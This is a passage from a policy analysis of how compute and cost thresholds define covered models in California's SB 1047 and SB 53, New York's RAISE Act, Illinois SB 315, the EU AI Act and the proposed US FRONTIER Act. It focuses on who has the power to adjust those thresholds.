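In practice, the power to raise or lower the compute threshold was therefore close to a power only to raise it, with a minimum that rose every year. The 30% figure is an assumption, and cloud prices can also rise when chips are scarce. But if compute became any cheaper, the cost floor would have excluded models that the original definition covered.

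Adjusting the floor for inflation would have made the problem slightly worse. Starting in 2026, the $100 million floor was to rise with California's consumer price index. At 3% annual inflation, two adjustments would have raised it to about $106 million, enough to buy about 3.1 × 10^26 operations after three years of falling compute prices. Tying the floor to the price of computing would have lowered it instead.

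The committee that proposed the updating power knew about this limit. It told legislators that if the cost of a 10^26 run fell below $100 million, and models of that size proved capable of critical harm, the floor "may need to be updated through legislative action". In the same analysis, it also presented the fixed floor as an advantage because no regulator could extend the law to smaller companies.

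However, the cost floor undermined one of the committee's reasons for letting the agency adjust the compute threshold. The committee gave two examples of when the threshold might need to change. In one, models trained with 10^26 operations turn out to be harmless, and testing them all would overwhelm the regulator once models a thousand times larger exist. The agency could have handled that by raising the threshold. In the other, better data and designs make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous. At 2024 prices such a model cost about $10 million to train, a tenth of the floor, so the bill would not have covered it even if the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25.

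The agency had a little more room to lower the fine-tuning threshold. At 2024 prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $30 million, so the agency could have lowered the threshold to 10^25 before the $10 million floor made further reductions ineffective. After three years of falling prices, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $10.3 million, leaving the agency with nearly no room to lower the threshold.

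A slowly rising floor did suit one of the bill's aims, which was to address unfamiliar abilities at the frontier. In this example the compute that $100 million buys grows 1.4-fold a year, while Epoch AI projects 4.6-fold annual growth for the largest training runs. The leading developers would have stayed far above the floor, and a company some way behind them would have avoided the cost of compliance.

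The fixed cost floor makes less sense for a law about specific dangers such as biological weapons. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, matching a 10^26 model from 2024 will cost about $1.3 million after three years. The May text would have covered such a model, which is why start-ups were alarmed. Under the final text, no regulation could have covered it.

### The dispute over the Frontier Model Division

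Many of the bill's opponents disliked both the threshold and a regulator's power to change it. In an August 2 letter to Wiener, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained of "arbitrary and shifting thresholds". It argued that the bill put no requirements or guardrails on the Frontier Model Division's power over the definition, and that start-ups would increasingly fall under the division's authority. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports a broader worry that a single body could decide what counted as safe.

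The firm was wrong that there were no guardrails. The California Legislature's July 3 text, current when the firm wrote, specified what the division's threshold had to reflect and which evidence to consider. It limited the division to models posing "the greatest risk" and placed the division under a board. California's usual rulemaking steps would also have applied. But the criteria were loose, and the division could probably have justified a lower threshold if it wanted one.

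The firm also misread the fine-tuning threshold, which applied only to someone who used 3 × 10^25 operations to modify a model that was already covered. It counted at least three existing models above that figure, though their developers had used the compute to train them from scratch, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year.

It was right, however, that the fine-tuning rule had no cost floor in July. From 2027 the division could have set the fine-tuning threshold as low as its criteria allowed, and a start-up that adapted someone else's large model might have become the developer of a new covered model. Wiener had been telling start-ups that the law would reach only models costing more than $100 million, which was true of models trained from scratch but not of fine-tuned ones.

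Andreessen Horowitz called even the $100 million floor "largely meaningless" because many young AI companies had raised more than that to pay for training. This was weak evidence, since a company's total funding is not the cost of training one model. The firm also drew a comparison with the supercomputer export controls of the 1990s, pointing out that those limits would now cover a smartphone. That comparison was weak too, because officials had repeatedly raised the limits, using the kind of power that the firm did not want California's regulator to have.

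Engine (2024), an advocacy group for start-ups, predicted that inflation and the price of computing would diverge. Regulators might then raise the compute threshold to follow the frontier or lower it because developers could do more with less, and either choice would show that the number was arbitrary. Engine preferred rules on harmful outputs and high-risk uses. It was right about prices, but the divergence protected start-ups that trained their own models. Because of the cost floor, the regulator already could not bring a cheap model under the law by lowering the compute threshold.

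Other critics objected to the floor itself. A coalition letter, posted on one signatory's site as the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), argued that the cost of a training run is not always clear. The signatories expected the division to investigate companies' accounts to find out, which would make its relationship with developers adversarial. They also noted that a company just above the floor would stay regulated indefinitely, while a rival could train a similar model months later without being regulated.

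The arithmetic supports that last complaint. If prices fall by 30% a year, a training run that costs $110 million in January costs about $92 million in July. The bill priced compute at the start of training, so a company that began in January would have had every duty under the law, while one that began training the same model in July would have had none. Under a compute threshold alone, both companies would have had the same duties.

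A month earlier, Wiener had defended the definition in an open letter to Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator. Wiener (2024), *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, argued that 10^26 was a clear way to leave out models that tests had already shown could not cause critical harm. The cost floor kept the law to the largest models, and the division's power would let it "adapt as we learn more about AI safety and risk". That power was his answer to Y Combinator's complaint that a fixed number would stop tracking capability. For the reasons above, it answered only half of the complaint, because the division could respond to large models becoming safer but hardly at all to small ones becoming dangerous.

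The sponsors, who included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth advocacy group Encode Justice, stressed that the bill would cover few developers. Encode Justice told legislators that models above 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million and did not yet publicly exist. This was a good response to concerns about immediate costs, but it didn't show which developers the law would cover in 2027.

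Legislators made several concessions in August. They dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have had the power to charge developers fees. They enlarged the board from five members to nine and required it to approve each new threshold. They also added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, which addressed Andreessen Horowitz's strongest objection. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill, states that the agency "cannot change the monetary thresholds".

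One August change instead gave the agency more freedom to choose a low compute threshold. It let the agency target models posing a "significant risk", whereas the July text had limited the division to those posing the greatest risk. Because of the cost floors, the change would rarely have made a difference.

### The veto

Newsom objected to the bill's focus on size and cost. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) warns that regulating only "the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. Newsom said the key question was whether a threshold should depend on cost and the number of computations or on a system's actual risks (reprinted by Vote Smart). He added that "adaptability is critical" when regulating a technology in its infancy.

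His other main objection was that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, as quoted in The Decoder.

The remark about adaptability seems at first not to fit a bill that told an agency to update its compute threshold every year. The governor would have appointed most of the board that approved the updates. If Newsom was worried that 10^26 would become too low and burden ordinary models, the agency could have raised it.

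The remark is much more apt as a criticism of the cost floor. A small model that was cheap to train would have stayed outside the law whatever the agency learned about it. Biden's order set its threshold for biological models at 10^23 operations. At 2024 prices, that much compute cost about $100,000, a thousandth of SB 1047's floor. The agency could not have created a similar threshold, because it had no power to waive the floor for one type of model.

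Wiener added the cost floor to reassure critics who had said the bill might cover too many models. Newsom then vetoed it partly because he considered it too narrow. The May text would have met some of his objection, since it also covered smaller models whose general performance matched that of a large one. It would still have missed specialised models that did badly on general benchmarks.

Newsom's objection about deployment has little to do with who sets the threshold, because changing the number would not have made the law depend on whether a hospital or a video game company was using the model. There is a reasonable case for ignoring deployment in a law about catastrophic misuse, since a model released for harmless purposes can still help someone build a weapon, and the developer often can't know before training how others will use it. The objection is stronger for everyday harms, such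 as a biased loan decision, but SB 1047 was not about those.

Some people who followed the bill doubted that these were his real reasons. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz called it unbelievable that Newsom found the bill not comprehensive enough, and suspected a political calculation after heavy lobbying. Outsiders cannot settle that, but Newsom's later conduct suggests that the size test alone did not decide the veto. A year later he signed SB 53, which also starts at 10^26 operations and leaves out smaller models, though its duties are lighter. SB 53 is less adaptable than SB 1047 was. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, legislators had removed a power for the attorney general to adjust the definition by regulation, to address opponents' concerns.

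## State frontier AI laws since SB 1047: California, New York and Illinois

No agency in California, New York or Illinois can change the threshold in its state's frontier AI law. All three legislatures set the same thresholds in statute, at more than 10^26 operations for a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue for a large frontier developer. Each legislature also told an agency to send it a yearly report that can recommend changes. Until September 2025, drafts of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine the covered developers by regulation.

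### The Working Group's advice

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of researchers, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, how the state should regulate. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), treats thresholds as imperfect but necessary. It finds compute the most attractive measure of a model's development cost, though best combined with other metrics for most purposes. It also cautions against general tests of a developer's size, such as headcount.

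The report recommends that policymakers set up ways to change both the number and the metric in a threshold over time. That was good advice, given how long the supercomputer controls kept a discredited unit. But either an agency or a legislature could make those changes, so the advice is compatible with both the July and the September versions of SB 53.

### How SB 53 lost its updating power

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded it into a transparency law that drew on the Working Group's recommendations, as Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes. The July text defined a "large developer" in two stages, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16:

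- Before January 1, 2027, it meant anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or had started to.
- From that date, it meant whatever the attorney general's regulation said. If there was no regulation yet, the original definition continued.

Unlike the agency in SB 1047, the attorney general would have written the whole definition of a large developer and could apparently have replaced compute with another metric.

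However, the definition could cover only "well-resourced" developers at the frontier. If the attorney general found that a poorer developer, or one well behind the frontier, might create a substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required a report to the legislature with a proposal. Covering that developer would have required a new law. Much like SB 1047's cost floor, the July text would therefore have missed a small company with a cheap and dangerous model.

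The committee added a $100 million revenue test in July. In September, legislators raised it to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power. A new analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists both changes among the concessions to opponents. Two technology industry groups opposed the bill outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce and others opposed it unless it was amended. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also reported that industry lobbying preceded the weakening of the bill.

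The September text also split up the attorney general's role. Under the July version, the attorney general would have defined the covered developers, received their incident reports and sued them. Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology advises on the definitions, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and the attorney general sues. This addresses the worry that a prosecutor might choose whom the law covers, but legislators could have addressed it equally well by giving the rulemaking power to another agency.

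A less noticed change exempted large developers' smaller models from transparency reports. In July, the bill required a large developer to publish a report on every new foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then distilled it into a small one would have had to report on both. The enacted law requires a report only on models that pass 10^26 operations themselves.

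### What the Department of Technology must consider

The enacted text, in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14*, tells the department to recommend each year whether and how to update three definitions, and gives an aim for each:

- "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development.
- "Frontier developer" should apply to developers of those models who are themselves at the frontier.
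- "Large frontier developer" should apply to frontier developers that are well resourced.

As under SB 1047, the definitions should keep up with technology, research and accepted standards. The department must also weigh five factors, which legislators carried over from the attorney general's abandoned power. Three are the practical criteria from the first section: early notice for developers, simplicity and outside verification. The other two are the views of interested groups and similar thresholds in international standards or federal rules.

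Legislators strengthened the last of these in September, so the department must now align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. The department currently has little to align with, because Congress has not yet enacted a definition and the NSA's threshold under President Trump's order is secret.

Read literally, the aims favour raising the compute threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast that dozens of models will soon exceed 10^26 operations. Those models can't all be at the frontier. The aims give much less support for lowering the threshold on the grounds that small models have become dangerous. The department could still recommend a lower threshold if the leading models themselves began to need less training compute, or it could recommend a different metric.

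The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that the value of SB 53 will depend partly on whether California keeps revising its definition of "frontier" as more companies become capable.

### The first assessment

The department does not appear to have published its first assessment by early December 2026, a few weeks before the deadline. In August, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of such reports, listed none as filed.

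The department collected public comments on the three definitions through an online form. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department would review only comments received before June 1, 2026, seven months before the deadline. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed to match a given model falls by nearly half in seven months. The comments also came too early to discuss the loss figures OpenAI published in November, although the department can look at those itself.

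Newsom did not wait, and in September he told the Government Operations Agency, which includes the department, to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. His request, set out in the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), covered placing evaluators inside AI companies, a "kill switch" for frontier models and a broader definition of safety incidents, but not the compute or revenue thresholds. The agency's recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include state standards for all AI companies and a power to order an emergency shutdown.

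On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analysed SB 53, introduced AB 1, which would amend that law. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the bill as a tougher SB 53 with evaluators inside the companies and a threshold of 10^25 operations. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) also reports that the bill would cover more companies.

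AB 1 would therefore lower the threshold tenfold, while the aims the legislature gave the department in 2025 favor raising it. AB 1 is only a bill, and its text may change. But it shows that legislators can propose changing a number fixed in statute within 15 months of the governor's signature. It would also make the threshold stricter, which the officials who ran the supercomputer controls never did in any of their main revisions.

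### If the legislature does not act

A recommendation from the department has no legal effect of its own. SB 53 doesn't require the legislature to vote on it, hold a hearing or reply. If legislators do nothing, the old number stays, whereas under the 1997 supercomputer act a new level took effect after a waiting period unless Congress stopped it. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* notes that the department may recommend a new scope but cannot make rules about it, though earlier versions of the bill had directed it to.

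Suppose the department recommends a threshold of 10^25 operations three years in a row and the legislature ignores it each time. A developer whose largest model used 9 × 10^25 operations would still have no duties under SB 53, and the attorney general could not sue it for failing to follow the recommendation.

Advice to raise the threshold might affect enforcement. If the department reported that models just above 10^26 operations were no longer worth regulating, the attorney general could decide not to sue their developers. Those developers would still be breaking the law if they failed to publish their reports, and a later attorney general could decide differently.

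The advice can also influence people outside the department. A published report gives legislators evidence and a specific number to put in a bill, and makes it harder to claim that nobody knew the threshold was out of date. The department also says it may publish comments with commenters' names, which would show which threshold each company asked for.

### New York and Illinois adopt California's numbers

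New York's RAISE Act began with its own definition. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 used the combined compute and cost test described in the first section, and also covered a model distilled from a covered model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The law firm Wiley gives these dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

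The amended text, the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, replaces the old definitions with California's. It now covers a cheap model above 10^26 operations but no longer covers a distilled model below that threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test.

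A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. From 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report that includes "recommended updates to this article, if any". It may recommend changes to any part of the law but, unlike California's department, doesn't have to review the definitions.

The New York office also has a general power to make rules that implement the law, and it may consider additional reporting requirements. It can therefore add to what covered developers must disclose, but it can't change the 10^26 figure, because the legislature put it in the statute.

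It might still affect coverage by deciding how to count operations. Say a developer spends 5 × 10^25 operations running a large model to produce training data, then 6 × 10^25 training a new model on that data. The law says the total "shall include" the original training run and later modifications, but doesn't mention the cost of producing the data. If the office decided to count it, the total would be:

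5 × 10^25 + 6 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The new model would be covered in New York, while a California court might count only the 6 × 10^25 operations and conclude that SB 53 didn't apply. The developer would probably challenge such a rule, and the office may never write one. But New York has an agency that can try to settle questions like this, as the Commerce Department did in its 2024 proposal.

Illinois has a more limited arrangement, in which the state's emergency management agency can recommend updates but cannot change the definitions itself. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The text from the Illinois General Assembly uses the same two thresholds. After consulting the attorney general, the agency must issue a report with any recommended updates by January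 1, 2029, and every year after that.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Who can change the thresholds | The legislature, by a new law | The same | The same |
| Who advises the legislature | Department of Technology | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
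| What the advice covers | The three definitions | Any part of the law, if the office has changes to suggest | Any part of the law, if the agency has changes to suggest |
| First report | By January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

The three laws use identical numerical thresholds but don't cover exactly the same developers. New York exempts academic research by its accredited universities. California and New York cover a developer that has started a training run and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. Illinois left out those words, so a company halfway through such a run is clearly a frontier developer in the other two states but could argue that it isn't one in Illinois yet.

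### When one state updates and the others do not

A model with 200 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training data uses about:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

If the model's developer has $800 million in annual revenue and has never trained a larger model, none of the three laws covers the company today. If California adopted AB 1's threshold of 10^25 and kept the $500 million revenue test, the company would become a large frontier developer there. It would have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to California, but it would have no duties in New York or Illinois. On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, roughly 70 models released by the end of 2027 would fall between AB 1's threshold and the current one.

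A state could also raise its threshold. If New York raised its threshold to 10^27 operations, a developer whose largest model used 4 × 10^26 would be covered only in California and Illinois. The developer's public documents would hardly change, since those two states would still require them. But New York's office would stop receiving the developer's incident reports, and the state's attorney general could no longer sue it under the RAISE Act.

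For duties to publish, a developer that operates in all three states effectively faces the lowest of the three thresholds:

effective threshold = min(T_California, T_New York, T_Illinois)

Any one state can therefore lower the effective threshold, but raising it from 10^26 would take all three. With separate legislatures in charge, a threshold that has come to cover too few models is easier to correct than one that has come to cover too many. An agency that heard mostly from the companies it regulates would probably find it easier to correct a threshold that covers too many.

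The staggered reports make some divergence likely. Even if the three advisers reached the same conclusion, Illinois legislators might not hear it from their own agency until two years after California's legislators did. They could copy California without waiting for that report. New York adopted California's definitions about six months after Newsom signed SB 53, and Illinois did so about three months later. But both states already had frontier AI bills in progress then, and a routine change to one number might attract less attention.

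### Uniformity and variation

Uniform definitions let a developer find out where it is covered with a single calculation. They also make the states' yearly summaries of safety incidents easier to compare, because each state counts incidents from the same group of models. Legislators in California and Illinois seem to accept the case for uniformity at least within their own states, since both states bar cities and counties from regulating frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model emerging across states.

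New York and Illinois copied a flaw in SB 53 when they adopted its threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the threshold would miss the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar American models.

The Working Group defended some variation among states, writing in a passage quoted by Government Technology that good policy can let them "carefully tailor policies to the specific needs of their constituents" and still leave room for federal action. This is a weak reason for different compute thresholds, since a model that can help someone build a weapon is equally dangerous in every state. It is a better reason for different duties, which depend on what each state's agencies can handle. Illinois requires outside audits and New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, but neither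 state needed its own definition of a frontier model to impose these requirements.

A stronger argument for different thresholds is that they would produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to learn more about AI risks before legislators decide on stricter rules. But SB 53 will reveal little about models below its threshold of 10^26 operations, because it encourages developers to report incidents with those models but doesn't require them to. If California lowered the threshold to 10^25, its incident reports would show whether models between the two thresholds cause serious problems. New York and Illinois could then decide whether to follow, unless Congress had pre-empted all three laws by then.

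## Limited delegation in the EU AI Act and the bills before Congress

The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but either the European Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments vote, can veto the change. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would let a Commerce Department official raise the American threshold above 10^26 operations but never lower it, even if evidence about smaller models supported doing so.

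The July text would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, so a state could not have made up for a federal threshold that was too high. By early December there were three stronger federal proposals, including a revised FRONTIER Act, and none would override stricter state laws.

### The EU's general standard and its presumption

The EU's AI Act classifies a model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This basic test is relative and contains no number, so the standard rises whenever someone builds a more capable model.

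Article 51 provides two routes into the class:

1. The model has high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate technical tools such as benchmarks. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.
2. The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, using criteria listed in Annex XIII.

The presumption matters more to developers than the standard behind it because they can estimate compute in advance. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. Companies reserve computing power well ahead, so they will usually know before training ends that they will meet the condition.

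The provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must show that the model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

This right becomes more useful as the threshold ages. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations in late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 23 times as much to train Grok-3, released in early 2025. The company could argue that its model is far behind the most advanced ones, and benchmark scores might well support it. Dozens of models will probably have passed 10^25 by then, and most of them can't be among the most advanced.

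The Commission could therefore reduce some overinclusion by accepting these arguments, without changing the threshold. But it would have to study each model separately, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that legislators expected few of these arguments to succeed. Raising the threshold would be simpler if dozens of providers deserved an exception.

### Designating a single model

The second route covers models below 10^25 operations. Annex XIII tells the Commission to consider:

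- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, including biological sequences
- benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
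- the number of registered end users

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision, if it has new reasons.

California's SB 53 doesn't cover a small model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations on the answers of a much larger one, however capable the small model is. In the EU, the scientific panel could send the Commission the model's benchmark results, and the Commission could designate that model alone. Lowering the general threshold to 5 × 10^24 would also bring in every other model above that level, including many that raise no concern.

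Designation depends on someone noticing the model, probably after its release, when people may already have copied it. The model must also be general-purpose. The Commission's indicative criterion for general-purpose models refers to generating language, images or video, so a model trained only on DNA might not qualify, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences.

### How the Commission can move the threshold

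Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a binding Commission measure that amends or supplements parts of an EU law.

The article gives two examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold: better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it, and more efficient hardware, which is a reason to raise it. Keeping up with the "state of the art" fits an increase more naturally, but the article does not prevent a decrease.

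Article 97 sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts from the member states. It also normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public feedback.
2. It adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Either institution can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority.
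4. If neither objects, the act takes effect. It can do so earlier if both confirm that they won't object.

Feedback and scrutiny together take about four to seven months, similar to the shortest ordinary route for a California regulation. Drafting takes additional time.

Under this procedure, the threshold changes if legislators do nothing. Under S. 2938, the 2025 Senate bill that Biometric Update describes, it would stay the same, because a new definition from the Energy Secretary would need a joint resolution of Congress. Such a resolution must pass both chambers and normally needs the president's signature, so passing one is little easier than passing a new statute. The bill's text on Congress.wiki also calls for a plan recommending standards and licensing requirements based on test results. Congress could receive good evidence about where the threshold belongs and still leave it unchanged.

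The European Parliament or the Council can revoke the delegation at any time. It runs for five years from August 1, 2024, and renews automatically unless either of them opposes renewal.

The Commission has less freedom over the metric than President Biden gave the Commerce Department in 2023. It can "supplement benchmarks and indicators", so it could add capability tests. It probably could not replace compute with an entirely different approach, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature. This limit matters less than it would in California, because the EU's underlying standard is already based on capability.

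The Commission does not appear to have used the power, or published a draft act that would use it, by December 2026. Its November 2025 package of amendments to the AI Act, known as the digital omnibus, also left the threshold unchanged. Between August 2024, when the law entered into force, and December 2026, the compute needed to match a given model fell by a factor of about 4.5 if training became 1.9 times more efficient each year, or about 13 if it became three times more efficient. That is a reason to lower the threshold. But dozens of models passed the 10^25 threshold over the same period, which is a reason to raise it. These competing reasons may help to explain why the Commission has done neither. Designation and the right to contest also make a change less urgent.

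### What the Commission's guidelines add

In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on how to apply the 10^25 figure. A provider should estimate its training compute before the main pretraining run begins. It may choose its own method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

The guidelines also answer a question that the American state laws leave open: whether to count compute spent on producing synthetic training data. Providers should generally count it unless the data is publicly accessible. Say a company spends 4 × 10^24 operations generating private data and 7 × 10^24 training a model on it:

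4 × 10^24 + 7 × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25

The presumption applies, although the training run alone would have stayed below the threshold.

A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. If the original is in the systemic-risk class but the modifier can't find out how much compute went into it, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The main threshold rises with the original model's training compute, much as it would have under SB 1047's June 2024 text.

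Guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission can revise them without giving Parliament or the Council a chance to object. If it stopped counting the operations used to generate private synthetic data, the total for the model in the example would drop to 7 × 10^24 and the presumption would no longer apply. The Commission can therefore use its counting rules to change which models near the threshold are covered, without changing the number in Article 51.

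### Who the July FRONTIER Act would cover

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, came from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Under that draft, a company needed more than $50 million in gross revenue to count as a frontier developer, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill removed the revenue test from the lowest tier and, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, created three categories of developer instead of two.

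| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a risk framework, hire an annual auditor and register with the government |
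| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The spending tests work like the company-level triggers that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025, but apply only to developers that have already passed the compute test. A company that spends $100 million, $300 million and $900 million in three successive years reaches a total of $1.3 billion, enough for the second tier if its revenue also qualifies.

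Section 3(f) would let the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The Under Secretary would have to choose the level that best includes the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes those that don't. The factors to consider include algorithmic and hardware efficiency, training costs, inflation and the effect on some of the companies concerned.

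The official would have to review the thresholds at least once every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision and the basis for it. This would make it harder to do nothing. But the official would only have to consider raising the thresholds, so one who thought they were already too high could comply by publishing a short explanation of why no increase was needed.

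Any increase would go through notice and comment and take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule. With the same review and comment periods as in the earlier 300-day example, the wait would be:

90 + 60 + 90 + 180 = 420 days

At Epoch AI's projected growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, the largest training runs would become almost six times larger in that time. The 180-day delay is also puzzling, because it gives companies time to prepare for new duties, and a rule under section 3(f) could only remove duties.

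The bill also has a small drafting problem. Section 3(f) refers to lettered subsections of section 2, such as "subsection (l)", but section 2 contains numbered paragraphs. The intended meaning is clear because the letters follow the order of the numbers, so (l) means paragraph 12. Congress would still do well to correct the references, since they identify which figures the official may change.

### Testing the increase-only power

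The power would handle overinclusion well. If tests showed that models between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations posed little danger, the official could raise the threshold to exclude them and concentrate on larger models. Under SB 53, raising the threshold would require a new law.

Now consider a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations that is very good at helping people make biological weapons. Say the official tests it, finds the danger serious, and concludes that the threshold should be 3 × 10^25. The instruction to include models that present catastrophic risk supports that number, but the official has no power to adopt it. In effect, each review would produce:

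new threshold = max(current threshold, level supported by the evidence)

In this example the larger value is 10^26, so the model stays outside the law.

The best way to reconcile the two provisions is to read the instruction as a guide to how far the official may raise a threshold, since it can't require a decrease that the official has no power to make. This reading makes the text workable, but the official's power is still too narrow to fully achieve the stated goal. It also makes the reference to algorithmic efficiency odd, because better algorithms could only be a reason to raise the compute threshold by less or leave it unchanged.

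The bill's emergency provisions would not cover the model either. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a "frontier model" that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under the bill. In the EU, the same model would already exceed the threshold for the presumption.

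According to the summary, federal officials could restrict covered models on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. Orders would expire after 45 or 90 days unless renewed, and developers could seek a hearing and go to court. Developers below the threshold would have neither the duties nor these protections. Other federal powers might still apply to their models, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026.

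A mistaken increase could also be hard to undo. If the official raised the threshold to 5 × 10^26 in 2029, a new training method might make models at 2 × 10^26 dangerous two years later. An agency can usually repeal its own rule, and repealing the 2029 rule would restore the statutory figure of 10^26. But a developer could argue that the repeal amounts to a decrease, which the bill doesn't authorise, and Section 3(f) doesn't settle whether it does. An official who feared that an increase might be permanent could reasonably hesitate to make one, so the restriction on decreases could also weaken the bill's remedy for overinclusion.

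An increase-only power suits the financial thresholds better, since inflation and rising AI budgets usually require upward corrections. But a laboratory that spends $3 billion over three years on models for its own use would not be a large frontier developer, because it has no revenue, and so would not have to publish a risk framework or hire an auditor. The official could not fix this, because that would require lowering the $50 million revenue threshold.

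### Protection for small developers

The case for the restriction is that a small company that stayed below 10^26 operations would know that no official could bring it under the law, whoever won the next election. It could raise money and plan training runs on that basis. Andreessen Horowitz objected to SB 1047's shifting thresholds largely because they would take away that kind of assurance.

Imposing duties on a new group of companies is a larger use of government power than releasing a group from duties it already has, so legislators may reasonably want to keep the power to impose duties and delegate only the power to remove them. This restriction could also help a bill pass by reassuring members who distrust regulators.

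The sponsors presented the bill as narrow. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and described the targets as a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

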